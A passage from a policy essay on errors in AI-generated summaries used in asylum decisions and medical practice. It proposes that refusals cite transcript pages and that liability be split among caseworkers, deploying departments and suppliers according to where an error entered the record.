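The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines concentrated on raising awareness of risks, but the new edition encourages judges to use AI and includes an appendix of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Some American advice goes further. A guide for judges described in eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge’s Guide* (2026) lists summarising briefs, transcripts and exhibits among the most promising uses, but treats weighing evidence and credibility as high-risk or inappropriate.

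Canada's federal and Manitoba labour boards refuse to accept affidavits or witness statements written by AI, according to Law360 Canada. This prevents a model's wording from becoming the record, but it doesn't help when a witness uses her own words and an official reads only an AI summary of them.

#### Making the rule enforceable

A rule against relying on summaries would be easier to enforce if it applied to the written decision. An official who refused a claim would have to cite the transcript page for every fact she held against the applicant. To write "the applicant claims that police officers followed her", the official would have to find the page, where she would read that the applicant only thought the people following her might be police. An appeal judge could check the citations in minutes.

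If a refusal relies on eight facts and each takes 70 seconds to find, the rule adds a little over nine minutes, well under the 23 minutes that caseworkers saved in the pilot. Links from the summary to the transcript would cut the time further.

Page references, like links, would not lead an official to an omitted fact elsewhere in the transcript. When a finding depends on something the applicant failed to do or say, the official should have to search the whole transcript for an explanation or put the point to the applicant before deciding. This would take longer in the cases where a mistaken refusal is most likely. The delay is acceptable in asylum cases but would be excessive for something like a disputed parking fine.

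### Divide liability by where the change entered

The last rule change would apply after an error has caused harm. A court would ask where the error entered the record and who could have prevented it, rather than the law choosing the signer, the deployer or the supplier in advance. No country appears to have adopted this rule for AI summaries, but courts already divide losses in other cases. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English court can split damages between parties liable for the same harm according to their responsibility for it. Calabresi's argument that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost also supports a division, since a supplier can fix a recurring fault more cheaply and a reviewer can fix an isolated one more cheaply.

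The injured person should not have to work out who was to blame. She would claim against the deployer, which holds the file, and the deployer could recover a share from the supplier. The saved versions would be the main evidence. A deployer that failed to keep them would bear the full cost, and a supplier whose product deleted drafts by design could not argue that the user had made the change. Both would have a financial reason to preserve the drafts, even where no law like SB 524 applied.

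Suppose the saved versions in the invented asylum case show that "might be police" became "police officers" in the first draft and that the caseworker approved it. The four duties would then apply as follows.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| To check the summary | The caseworker, if the department gave her the transcript and enough time. Otherwise the department. |
| To explain the error | The department, to the applicant. The supplier, to the department. |
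| To correct it | The department, in the file and in every document that repeated it. The supplier, if the fault recurs. |
| To pay for the harm | The department first. It recovers a share from the supplier if the supplier knew of the fault or the tool exceeded an agreed error limit. |

The caseworker would not pay anything herself. If she had time to open the transcript but approved the summary without doing so, her employer could discipline her. If she had 40 summaries to approve that day, the managers who set the target should answer for the missed check.

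Responsibility for the missing reason should be divided slightly differently. The saved versions would show that the model dropped the brother's arrest, but a caseworker who checked every statement in the summary could still have missed the omission. The department should therefore bear more of the responsibility because it failed to test for omissions, and so should the supplier if it had advertised the summaries as complete.

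If the first draft had correctly read "might be police" and the caseworker had shortened it, the supplier would owe nothing. The department would still have to correct the file and pay, since employers are generally responsible for mistakes their staff make at work. If the applicant's own recording showed that she had said something else, the error would have come from the interpreter or the transcription, and neither the caseworker nor the summariser could have prevented it.

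In an asylum case, the department may not have to pay much. An applicant who is wrongly refused can usually get a new decision but not damages for the refusal, although UK data protection law allows compensation for some harm, including distress, caused by a breach. The department's main expense would probably be the appeal. Dividing the cost does little for an applicant who has spent a year waiting or has already been removed from the country. This is a reason to put more effort into catching distortions before the decision than into allocating the cost afterwards.

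Suppliers and deployers might also spend more on arguing about an error than the error cost. A clinic facing a £2,000 claim can't afford an expert to testify about a language model. Fixed shares of liability would be cheaper. For example, the supplier and deployer could each pay half whenever the error was in the first draft and the reviewer missed it, with a right to argue for a different split in large cases. Fixed shares would sometimes be unfair to a supplier whose customer never read the drafts, or to a clinic that had reported the same fault three times.

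Large suppliers could try to avoid their share of liability through contracts. A small practice has little say over the terms when it buys an AI scribe, and a supplier could require it to cover all losses from errors the practice failed to catch. The EU's product liability rules already prevent a contract from taking away an injured patient's claim against the manufacturer. Legislators would need a similar restriction on contracts between suppliers and small deployers to stop suppliers from shifting their share when contracts are renewed.
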